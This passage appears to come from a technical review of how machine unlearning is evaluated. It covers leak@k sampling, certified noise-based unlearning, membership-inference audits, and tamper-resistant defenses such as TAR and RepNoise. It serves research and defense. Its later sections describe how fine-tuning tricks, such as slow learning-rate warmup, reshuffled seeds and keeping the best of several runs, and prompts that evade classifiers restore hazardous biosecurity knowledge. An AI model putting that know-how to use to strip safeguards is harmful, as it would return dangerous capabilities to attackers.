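### How leakage grows with repeated tries

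For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used 400 questions about 20 authors that a Llama model with about a billion parameters was meant to forget. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the true one. The table shows results with a temperature and top-p of 1, which leave the model's probabilities unaltered. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. LoUK and BLUR-NPO are more recent methods, and RULE is the method Reisizadeh and colleagues developed.

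| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 | leak@128 minus retrained model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | +26.4 points |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% | +21.3 points |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% | +12.3 points |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% | 0 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% | −2.0 points |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% | −7.0 points |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | −58.1 points |

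The average leak rate hid much of the change between greedy decoding and sampling. The NPO model leaked on 19% of the questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. These rates are close because two opposite shifts nearly canceled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7% of samples, while questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

The top-p limit mattered more than the temperature. With a limit of 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as k grew, even at a temperature of 1. Such a low limit often leaves only one token to choose from, so repeated tries produce similar answers.

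On MUSE's news articles, the score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. For NPO, it rose from 0.23 with one try to 0.94 with 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that once a model happens to sample the first token of an erased answer, it assigns high probability to the rest. In their example, the answer is the price of a driving test, £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 an average probability of 0.18, but the average for later tokens rose as high as 0.86. These averages come from two leaking samples, and a model that had never encountered the price might also give "50" a high probability after "£45.".

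The WMDP tests on hazardous biology used Zephyr-7B. Under unrestricted sampling, RMU's leakage rose with k on both multiple-choice questions and free-form answers graded by another model, but it was almost zero when temperature and top-p were both 0.2. NPO's multiple-choice score stayed at 26% for every k, and its free-form answers were often gibberish. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for RMU and 12.4% for the original model.

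Leak@k works poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model guessing at random among four options would answer correctly at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. A rising curve on such questions is therefore not by itself evidence that hazardous knowledge remains, and NPO's flat curve mainly shows that repeated tries gave the same result.

### What a retrained model can guess

The first table in the leak@k paper shows how repeated sampling can turn up a correct answer by guessing. A news article in the forget set reported that a bus route to Hel in Poland would change its number from 666 to 669. Under greedy decoding, neither the unlearned models nor the model retrained without the article gave the new number. When each model was sampled 64 times, the most revealing sample from every model, including the retrained one, gave it. In two other examples, the retrained model produced the correct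 amount of stolen data (100 gigabytes) and the correct number of job cuts (11,000) within 128 samples.

These models may have guessed, since 669 is close to 666 and 100 gigabytes is a round number. Because the stories are real, the retrained model could also have learned the facts from another text. Finding the right answer among 64 samples is therefore not enough to show that an unlearned model has kept it.

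TOFU rules out the second explanation because it uses fictional authors. The retrained model's 62.2% at 128 tries must therefore come from guessing or from a judge that is too lenient. Many of the questions are about things like genre, which have only a few plausible answers. An evaluator who treated every correct answer as a leak would conclude that a model with no knowledge of these authors leaks on most questions.

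Evaluators should therefore measure leakage as the difference between the unlearned and retrained models at the same k, with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. At every k, the original model, GradDiff and NPO leak clearly more than the retrained model, while LoUK and BLUR-NPO leak less. At least on TOFU, this weakens the paper's conclusion that almost all existing methods fail.

The comparison is also better evidence for the effect of sampling than the rising curves are. NPO removes about 69% of the gap between the original and the retrained model with one answer, but only about 53% with 128 answers. These figures already exclude the retrained model's own guesses, so repeated sampling seems to bring out knowledge that single answers miss.

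A benchmark-wide average can still hide a leak, because a model may score unusually low on some questions and retain the answers to others. Evaluators should therefore also compare the unlearned and retrained models on each question, which takes many samples. If the unlearned model answers a question correctly in 4 of 200 samples and the retrained model in none of 200, a difference at least that large in that direction would arise about 6% of the time if both models had the same true rate.

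### RULE and answers that are too unlikely

RULE is designed to lower leak@k directly. After an initial round of unlearning, it samples 20 answers to each forget-set question, adds the leaking answers to the forget set, and trains on them. It repeats this three times and uses a similar procedure to protect retained knowledge. On TOFU, it reduced leak@128 to 4.1%, and the model did slightly better than the original on retained questions.

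But RULE trained on the same 400 TOFU questions it was tested on, and the judge that scored the test also selected the training examples. On MUSE, where Reisizadeh and colleagues generated separate training questions, the gain was much smaller. RULE lowered a BLUR-NPO model's score at 128 tries from 0.79 to 0.68. The score on retained questions also fell, from 0.24 to 0.20. Their comparison of methods on MUSE has no row for a retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.68 is guessing.

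RULE's result on TOFU is also far below the retrained model's 62.2%, which is a sign of over-unlearning. The answers the model has learned to avoid may be informative.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on invented private records, including postcodes, and then applied five unlearning methods. Their test gives the model a question and the opening words of the answer. At each position, the test picks the valid character that the model rates least likely. One form of gradient ascent had appeared to erase the postcodes completely, but the test recovered about 97% of them because gradient ascent had made the correct characters less likely than the others. On a retrained model, the same procedure left the postcode score unchanged, so the result was not due to guessing. The postcode test covered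 only five people.

The test needs access to the model's token probabilities, and Hu and colleagues did not try it on RULE. But the TOFU version of RULE in the table uses gradient ascent on the correct answers, so it could have the same weakness. Evaluators who compare an unlearned model with a retrained one should therefore check for scores that are far too low as well as too high.

NPO was harder to reverse in this way. Hu and colleagues took the N most likely postcodes from an NPO model and compared them with N random guesses. For N of 10 or more, the best of the model's postcodes was closer to the truth than the best random guess. Comparing against random guesses is another way to control for guessing, and it is useful when there is no retrained model, but it works only for facts with a known format.

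A leak@k score measures only what the model writes, even if it matches a retrained model's score. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a decoder trained on a late layer's internal states answered a news question with the correct year, 2005, when the NPO model had answered 2004. The paper's method, which trains against such decoders, reduced leak@64 on TOFU by 82.7%. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the remaining score is close to a retrained model's or well below it.

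### Corrupting the prompt instead of the model

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene on each prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, put a small classifier in front of the language model. If the classifier flags a prompt as related to the forget set, the system corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, before the model processes them. Other prompts pass through unchanged.

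A retrained model would rarely refuse, so the developers use corruption rather than a standard refusal. They choose its strength, a single number σ, in advance so that the model's scores resemble those expected from a retrained model. To find σ, they try slightly higher and lower values and move towards the better one. The method reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.2% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, with no loss on MMLU.

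The corruption may vary between queries even though σ is fixed. Some versions set selected numbers to zero or flip their signs, so a given prompt always gets the same corruption. The version used for WMDP adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Under this description, the noise could be drawn afresh for each query or drawn once and reused, so an evaluator would need to check how a particular system implements it.

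Resubmitting a prompt under a fixed corruption changes only the random choice of words in the answer, but fresh noise also gives each attempt a new corruption. An unusually weak corruption might leave enough of the question intact for the model to answer it. Single-try accuracy on WMDP would not measure that risk, and neither would sampling many answers after a single noise draw, so a leak@k test would have to draw new noise for every answer.

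Rewording the prompt may be more effective than repeating it, because the intact original model answers any prompt the classifier misses. The first TOFU classifier missed 7.52% of forget-set prompts with jailbreak-like text added, and training on altered prompts reduced this to 1.75%. If misses were independent, at least one of 20 rewordings would get through 79% of the time with the first classifier and 30% with the second. Real misses are probably correlated, which would lower these odds, but a search for prompts that fool the classifier could raise them. Other researchers found that the first WMDP classifiers recognized hazardous questions by a line naming the subject and largely ignored the questions themselves. Liu and colleagues then retrained them without that line.

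They call their goal "weak unlearning", meaning that the outputs should resemble a retrained model's, and assume that users cannot access the weights. They concede that anyone with the weights can bypass the classifier, and that the design doesn't address attackers who try to defeat it. So they make a statistical claim about the outputs and a limited behavioral claim, but no informational claim.

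Hu and colleagues argue that such methods do not truly remove information, because the original model remains in place. They say the same of methods that change only how output words are selected. They left both kinds out of their main experiments because an auditor with the weights could recover the information immediately. The objection matters most when someone has asked for private data to be deleted, since the company would still have a model that can reproduce the data.

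## Noise-based unlearning with and without a proof

Most claims about unlearning rest on failed attacks, so a better attack can overturn them. Certified unlearning offers a proof instead. As in randomized smoothing, the proof relies on random noise. The noise makes the models that unlearning could produce overlap so heavily with those that retraining without the data could produce that no test can reliably tell which process was used. Other methods add similar noise without a proof, so claims about them still depend on failed attacks.

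### A limit on every attack

Training and unlearning can both involve random choices, so each produces a range of possible models, some more probable than others. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare these probabilities. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained one. The unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

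$$\Pr[U\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in T]+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in T]+\delta$$

This must hold for every training set and every example that someone might ask to have removed. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. Retraining from scratch meets the definition with both numbers at zero. The definition comes from differential privacy, which requires that a trained model hardly depend on any single example. A model trained that way needs no unlearning, but usually loses a lot of accuracy.

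Unlearned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects its own weight, and that weight is exactly zero if the example was absent. If an unlearning method leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who looks at it can tell that the example was there. Adding random noise much larger than 0.001 to both the unlearned and the retrained weights would hide the difference.

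The definition also limits what an attacker can achieve. Take T to be all the models for which the attacker would answer "this model unlearned the example". The probability that U is in T is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability that R is in T is the false-positive rate (FPR), so

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can detect at most about 2.7% of true cases. This bound holds even for attackers with the weights and unlimited computing power, and for attacks not yet invented. As with randomized smoothing, gradient masking can't inflate the guarantee.

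Even at ε = 1, an attacker who cares equally about both kinds of error could be right up to 73% of the time. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 4.6, it allows an attacker to detect 99% of true cases with the same 1% false-alarm rate.

### Hiding the error of a Newton step

Guo and colleagues apply the idea to linear classifiers with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and, with their regularization, has a single lowest point. Removing an example moves that point. Their method estimates the new position with one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss:

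$$\mathbf{w}^-=\mathbf{w}^*+H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here w* is the vector of trained weights, Δ is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, and H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. For least-squares regression, the step reaches the new minimum exactly, so the method needs no noise. For logistic regression, the step ends slightly away from the minimum, and the gradient at that point is a small nonzero vector u whose direction may reveal something about the removed example.

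To hide u, the developer adds a random linear term b·w to the loss during the original training. Weights with a leftover gradient of u under the noise b are the exact minimum under the noise b − u. An observer who doesn't know b therefore can't tell whether the model comes from imperfect unlearning or from perfect retraining with slightly different noise. If the noise is spread widely enough, both explanations are about equally likely. For Gaussian noise, the required standard deviation σ is

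$$\sigma=\frac{c\,\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon},\qquad \delta=1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$$

where ε′ is the greatest length that u can have. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so the noise must be 4.4 times as large as the worst possible error. Calculating ε′ in advance requires a limit on the size of each example's gradient. The errors from successive removals add up, and once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain.

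On a dataset of a million photographs of scenes, supporting more than 10,000 removals before retraining, with ε = 1, lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining. But the classifier was a linear layer on top of a network trained on other, public images, and the guarantee did not cover that network. In a separate test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections because the model had relied on them most.

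### Noise at every step

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, add noise at every step of both training and unlearning. To unlearn, they continue training on the retained data with the update

$$y_{k+1}=\Pi\left(y_k-\eta\nabla f(y_k)+\sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\,W_k\right)$$

where f is the average loss on that data, η is the step size, W_k is fresh Gaussian noise, and Π keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero.

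Because of the noise, the weights never settle at one point. After enough training they wander according to a stable probability distribution that depends on the training data. Replacing one example among many shifts this distribution only slightly. Each unlearning step then brings the model's distribution closer to that of a retrained model, while the noise blurs what is left of the old one. If ε₀ is the initial gap between the two distributions, the gap after K steps is at most

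$$\varepsilon_0\,e^{-(R_0+R_1+\cdots+R_{K-1})/\alpha}$$

R_k is the guaranteed progress at step k. The gap is a Rényi divergence of order α, which converts to an (ε, δ) guarantee. Unlearning takes less computation than retraining because it starts with a small gap.

In tests with logistic regression, one noisy step was enough to unlearn one example with about the same accuracy as retraining for 10,000 steps. Unlearning 100 examples at ε = 1 took up to roughly 2,500 steps.

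The theorem requires a smooth loss and bounded gradients, and a developer can bound the gradients by clipping them. It doesn't require a convex loss, so in theory it covers many neural networks. But without convexity, the guaranteed progress per step depends on a constant that grows exponentially as the noise shrinks. If the weights can move a distance of about 1 from zero and each step adds noise with a variance of 0.02, that constant contains a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, which makes the guaranteed progress practically zero. For this reason, Chien and colleagues tested only logistic regression.

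### How far the proofs reach

More recent proofs cover neural networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a guarantee for noisy fine-tuning on the retained data that requires no assumptions about the loss function. The method first restricts the size of the weights, then adds enough noise to hide their starting values.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that a worst-case guarantee of this kind must hold for any starting weights, including random ones. If it guaranteed a good model after a certain number of steps, the same procedure would also train a good model from scratch in that many steps. It therefore can't guarantee both good performance and an advantage over the fastest retraining, though the method may do better in practice.

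Better analysis can reduce the noise needed. Differential privacy has to hide a change to any possible dataset, so it needs enough noise for the worst case. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) observe in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning only needs to hide the deleted data given one particular retain set. If the retained data largely determine the model, a deletion can't change it much, and less noise gives the same certificate.

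The usual unlearning methods for large language models still lack certificates. Yu and colleagues note that certified methods typically either need more than gradients from the forget set or restrict the original training, while most practical methods for language models do neither. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) report in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that most certificates still require a convex loss, and that only a handful of recent methods avoid this. Their tests used a small image classifier and a two-layer text model.

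### Altered copies of forgotten images

A certificate limits how reliably anyone can detect unlearning, but it doesn't make the unlearned and retrained models agree on every input. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, slightly altered forgotten training images and checked whether the unlearned model still classified them correctly when a retrained model did not. They call this residual knowledge. For an image x with label y, they measure it as

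$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

where m is the unlearned model, a is the retrained model, and x′ is a random image within a distance τ of x. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognizes more of the altered copies. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge when the alterations had a size of about 0.03. In a smaller test, one method was close to the retrained model on standard scores, but its ratio stayed above 1.

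Hsu and colleagues also prove that such disagreement is "inevitable" even for certified models, but the theorem is weaker than that word suggests. The probability of disagreement it guarantees, on an image or a nearby copy, is at most 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), which is about 0.03% when ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

These results don't break the certificate, which limits every test of the model, including tests with altered images. Two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree on some altered copies. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's ratio to exactly 1, which amounts to comparing it with itself. Comparing independently retrained models would show how much of the 7% is ordinary variation. The experiments also ran supposedly certified methods on deep networks, where the proof by Guo and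 colleagues, for one, doesn't apply. But testing on altered copies adds little work to an evaluation and may reveal differences that standard scores miss.

To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues train the model not to recognize the altered copies. This kept the ratio near 1 for very small alterations and lowered it for larger ones. They consider a ratio below 1 tolerable, although for the statistical claim it would suggest over-unlearning.

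### Noise without a proof

Two papers tried noise as a defense against an attacker who has kept a copy of the original model. An ordinary certificate doesn't cover this attacker, because it describes only the final model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that even exact retraining is vulnerable. Their attacker had the first half of each forgotten news passage and used the differences between the original and retrained models to predict the rest. With Phi-1.5, a small language model, the attack reproduced 22.4% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.1% using the original model alone.

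Wu and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to every update during retraining. With enough noise, the attack did little better than one using only the original model. No change to the retrained model could have reduced the attack's success much further, since the attacker still has the original. But the retrained model's score on retained text fell almost to that of the pretrained model it started from. They also did not report an adaptive attack designed for the added noise.

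*TRACE* (2026) reconstructs forgotten text without knowing how it begins. It also compares the models before and after unlearning, but the unlearning is done with approximate methods such as gradient ascent. As a defense, the paper limits the size of each unlearning update and adds noise in proportion to it, which it describes as a heuristic with no formal privacy guarantee. At the highest noise level, the overlap between the reconstructed and forgotten text fell from 0.875 to 0.406. The noise also weakened the unlearning. The model's perplexity on forgotten text, which is higher for less familiar text, fell from 20.17 to 16.30.

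This paper did adjust its attack. Without noise, unlearning changed the stored vectors of only those tokens that appeared in the forgotten text, so the attacker could identify them by their changed vectors. Noise changed the vectors of the whole vocabulary, so the adjusted attack selected the tokens whose vectors changed most. It remained effective at lower noise levels. At the two highest levels, only about 6% of the tokens it selected belonged to the forgotten text, and the reconstructions were much poorer. An overlap of 0.406 is still higher than the 0.283 that a simpler version of the attack achieved without noise when it ranked text using only the original model.

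Both experiments use noise only during training, so expectation over transformation would be the wrong test, as it is for the RMU variants trained with noise.

*Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends certification to the whole sequence of models a developer releases, making it hard to distinguish from a sequence produced by exact retraining. This guarantee is stronger, but it would not necessarily stop the attack by Wu and colleagues, which works even against exact retraining.

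### Attacks tailored to each example

When there is no proof, membership inference can test the statistical claim. The attacker receives the final model and an example, and must determine whether the developer unlearned the example or never used it. The attacker knows the training and unlearning algorithms and can adapt the attack to them. If the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no attacker can do better than guessing. However, a weak attack may do no better than guessing even when the distributions differ.

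Many evaluations use a population attack, which applies one rule to all examples, such as a threshold on the loss. These attacks can be inaccurate. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hsu and colleagues, a standard attack labeled 96.3% of forgotten images as training data after unlearning by noisy gradient descent. It also labeled 77.5% of them as training data for a model retrained without them.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced attacks on unlearning that are tailored to each example. The attacker trains many models that have unlearned the example and many that never used it, then checks which group the target model resembles more. Suppose a typical photograph of a dog has a loss of about 0.05 after unlearning and 0.10 if the model never used it, while an unusual photograph has losses of 2 and 3. No single threshold separates both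 pairs, so the attacker needs a different threshold for each photograph.

With these attacks, Hayes and colleagues could easily distinguish many unlearned models from retrained ones, for both image classifiers and the language model PaLM 2. They concluded that weaker attacks had created a "false sense of privacy". They also found that models unlearn examples at different speeds, so no single stopping point protects all examples equally. Two leading methods increased leakage for more than half of the training examples the developer meant to keep.

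An attack tailored to each example can still have a low average success rate if most of the examples are easy to protect. Models memorize some examples much more than others, and a small random forget set may contain few of the vulnerable ones. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore targeted vulnerable examples. For a method based on gradient ascent, their attack had a true-positive rate of at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 1%. For selected seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, the rate reached 54%. If δ is negligible, a certificate with ε = 1 would cap both rates at about 2.7%, while a rate of 20% means that ε is at least about 3, and 54% means that it is at least about 4. Targeting vulnerable examples is fair because a certificate has to cover every example that someone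 might ask to remove.

Naderloui and colleagues also separate two questions that evaluations often merge. One is whether an attacker with only the final model can tell an unlearned example from one the developer never used. The other is whether an evaluator can tell the unlearned model's output on an example from a retrained model's. Training that makes membership harder to infer can hinder the attacker without making the model behave like a retrained one.

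### From attack results to ε

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use membership inference to estimate ε. In each run, they train on a random half of a pool of candidate examples, hold out the other half, and then unlearn the half they trained on. The auditor guesses from the final model which half each example belonged to, and may skip uncertain ones. A small ε limits how many guesses can be right, so a high score sets a lower bound on ε.

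On CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen forget sets, this lower bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retained data. The values can be this high because the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run. The bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, so results on one dataset may not carry over to another.

The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method that takes a Newton-style step and then adds Gaussian noise to every weight. When the forgotten and retained images came from mostly different classes, the bound was only 10, which is still too large to offer meaningful protection. The method has a proof, but only for convex losses, and the audited network's loss was not convex. An evaluator therefore has to check a proof's assumptions against the model in use.

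The noisy fine-tuning method from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* scored close to zero, which is consistent with its certificate. However, it also scored close to zero when the developers' stated ε was 100,000, a value that permits almost any leakage. The audit used only six large batches of examples and 100 runs, so even perfect guessing would have produced a bound of only about 3.2. The method's score is therefore not directly comparable with those of the uncertified methods, but it means the auditor guessed hardly better than chance.

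The audit was more informative on a simple convex problem where the proven ε was 10. Its best lower bound was 2.5, so the true value could lie anywhere between 2.5 and 10.

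## Unlearning that is meant to resist fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them, and doing so on a handful of examples was enough to undo RMU. Some researchers have therefore tried to build unlearning that survives further training. The attacker changes the model instead of the prompt but still follows gradients, so a method can again look strong because it disrupts the attack used to test it.

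### From changing inputs to changing weights

Fine-tuning repeats the update

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^{t}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^{t};D_{\text{attack}})$$

where L is the loss on the attacker's text and η is the learning rate. No natural limit like the image attacker's ε applies to changes in the weights, so the threat model has to limit something else, usually the number of training steps, the amount of data or the computing power. With no limit at all, an attacker could train the knowledge into any model, so a claim to resist fine-tuning is a claim about cost.

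A defender can make fine-tuning look harder without removing anything from the model. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs their product. An attacker wants to raise the output from 1 to 2 and uses the loss ½(ab − 2)². If both weights start at 1, a learning rate of 0.1 brings the output within 1% of the target in ten steps. If the defender instead sets a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, the output is still 1, but the gradient for b changes from −1 to −1,000, and the same learning rate sends the output to about 100,000 in one step. An evaluator who tried only that learning rate would report that fine-tuning had failed. With a learning rate of one millionth, the attacker reaches the target in one step.

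*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an adaptive attacker can efficiently bypass any mechanism that resists fine-tuning only by changing how fast the fine-tuning converges. Such a mechanism still makes fine-tuning somewhat harder in practice.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, apply the idea of adversarial training to weights. Their method, TAR, begins with an unlearning step similar to RMU, but applied at every layer and with a separate random vector for each token. It then minimizes

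$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);D_{\text{TR}}\big)\right]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model still does badly on held-out forget-set text. The second term preserves the model's predictions and internal states on other text, and the two constants λ set the relative weight of the two terms.

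In each of 750 rounds, the training program runs a 64-step attack, measures L_TR at several points in the attack, and adjusts the starting weights. Differentiating through all 64 steps would take too much computation, so the program treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights and applies the gradient found at the attacked weights directly to the starting ones. BPDA makes the same approximation when it treats the derivative of a rounding step as 1.

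Tamirisa and colleagues first used an L_TR that rewarded a high attacker's loss, but the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few simulated steps, after which it soon fell again. They then switched to rewarding entropy, so that the attacked model spreads its next-token probability as evenly as possible. This kept the attacker's loss high along the whole simulated path. Their stated aim, to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value", describes a stalled optimizer, and a model can meet it with the knowledge still in its weights.

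For biosecurity, TAR trained against six simulated attackers, which combined three choices of text with two learning rates. All six updated every weight, used the same optimizer and started at the full learning rate. The test used 26 attackers, each running for 500 steps. They differed in optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size and text, and two used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLMU is an earlier method that raises the loss on forget-set text.

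| Model | WMDP biosecurity, before attack | WMDP biosecurity, average after attack | MMLU, other subjects, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR's first step alone | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The simulated attacks clearly produced the resistance, but they also lowered scores on other subjects by more than twelve points. The resistance depended heavily on which attackers were on the training list. An attacker that switched between forget-set and retain-set text partway through had broken an earlier version, restoring accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of that attacker to the list lowered this to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It also suggests that an attacker missing from the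 list might do much better than the average.

Their loss curves are another reason for doubt. In one 1,000-step attack, the loss on biosecurity text never fell below 7, which is equivalent to guessing among about 1,100 equally likely tokens at every position. A model that knew no biology but could read English would predict the text far better, so a lack of biology knowledge cannot explain the plateau. Tamirisa and colleagues also concede that when an attack fails to restore the hazardous knowledge, the attacked model does badly on the subjects it was supposed to retain. They reply that preserving those abilities is up to the attacker. That is fair if the claim is about how hard the attack is, but a low score from a model that fine-tuning has broken is poor evidence that the knowledge was missing.

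### The same attacks with other seeds and settings

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the released TAR model and a related method, RepNoise, within the threat models their developers had set. RepNoise pushes a model's representations of harmful questions toward Gaussian noise at every layer. This is meant to keep the model refusing those questions after fine-tuning.

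RepNoise's developers fed the attacker's examples to the model in a fixed order, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the same attack made an undefended one.

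TAR's results varied in the same way. The developers had reported that two of three published attacks failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45%. Across five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found part of the cause. A software library had been replacing their random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps but found that the plateau was consistent across seeds for 500 steps. They had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, which supplied the figures in the table above, they claim resistance for hundreds of steps.

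Small changes in implementation also mattered. A widely used fine-tuning program attacked both models more reliably than the developers' own code. RepNoise's code included padding tokens in the attacker's loss, so the attack partly trained the model to predict the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long.

Qi and colleagues then examined why some attacks on TAR still failed. Gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and the loss shot up. They suspected that these early updates were damaging the model, as the oversized step does in the two-weight model above. Without using more computation, they made the learning rate rise more slowly at the start and decay afterwards. The loss fell smoothly almost to zero, and the attack largely restored the model's accuracy every time, which is strong evidence that the original attacks had failed for numerical reasons. None of TAR's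 six simulated attacks had used such a slow start.

Fine-tuning on biology text from the retain set also restored much of TAR's accuracy, although that text should not contain the answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on economics raised WMDP accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Their test used a tenth of the learning rate and a more distant subject, so the two results don't conflict. (How far quick recovery proves that a model kept its knowledge is a separate problem.)

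An earlier release of the TAR model had a simpler weakness. It scored at chance in the benchmark's usual format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues added the model's normal chat formatting and read its full answers. The developers traced this to biology text accidentally included in the retain set. Retraining fixed the problem, but the retrained model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attacks without fine-tuning also defeat some safeguards of this type.

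### The attacker keeps the best run

In fine-tuning, the randomness is in the attack rather than the defense, and comes mainly from the order of the data. An attacker can run it several times and keep the best model, so the chance of success grows with each run, as it does for someone who resubmits a prompt. If the runs are independent, an attack that works on 20% of seeds has about a 49% chance of working at least once in three runs, 67% in five, and 89% in ten. If a threat model limits the attacker's computing power, the limit should cover all the runs combined.

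An evaluator can conclude little from a few failed runs of an attack. At 95% confidence, three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, and five in a row with a rate of up to 45%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 straight failures.

For a security claim, the best attack within the budget matters more than the average one, because an average can hide attacks that succeed. If a successful run restores accuracy to 65% and a failed one leaves it at 25%, an attack that works on one seed in five averages 33%, which looks like a modest recovery. TAR's revised score of 35.2% is an average over 26 attackers with three seeds each. The average would be the same if one run in six restored everything and the others restored nothing. Qi and colleagues point out that the original evaluation had averaged over 28 attackers, including two that used LoRA and had already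 largely broken the defense.

### Leaving the text out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from ever learning about biological threats. They filtered related text out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the keyword list would have removed. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' abilities outside biology.

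Filtering does not train a model against any attacker, real or simulated. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with prompts containing worked examples, prompts found by gradient search, optimized perturbations of the models' internal states, and fine-tuning. The longest attack fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. They ran it four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models withstood attack more than ten times as long as models protected after training by circuit breaking, which scrambles the representations of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

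Step counts exaggerate how much longer this attack was than TAR's tests. It ran for twenty times as many steps but used only about five times as many text sequences. At 16 sequences per step, it used about 160,000 in total, while 500 steps with TAR's usual batch of 64 use 32,000.

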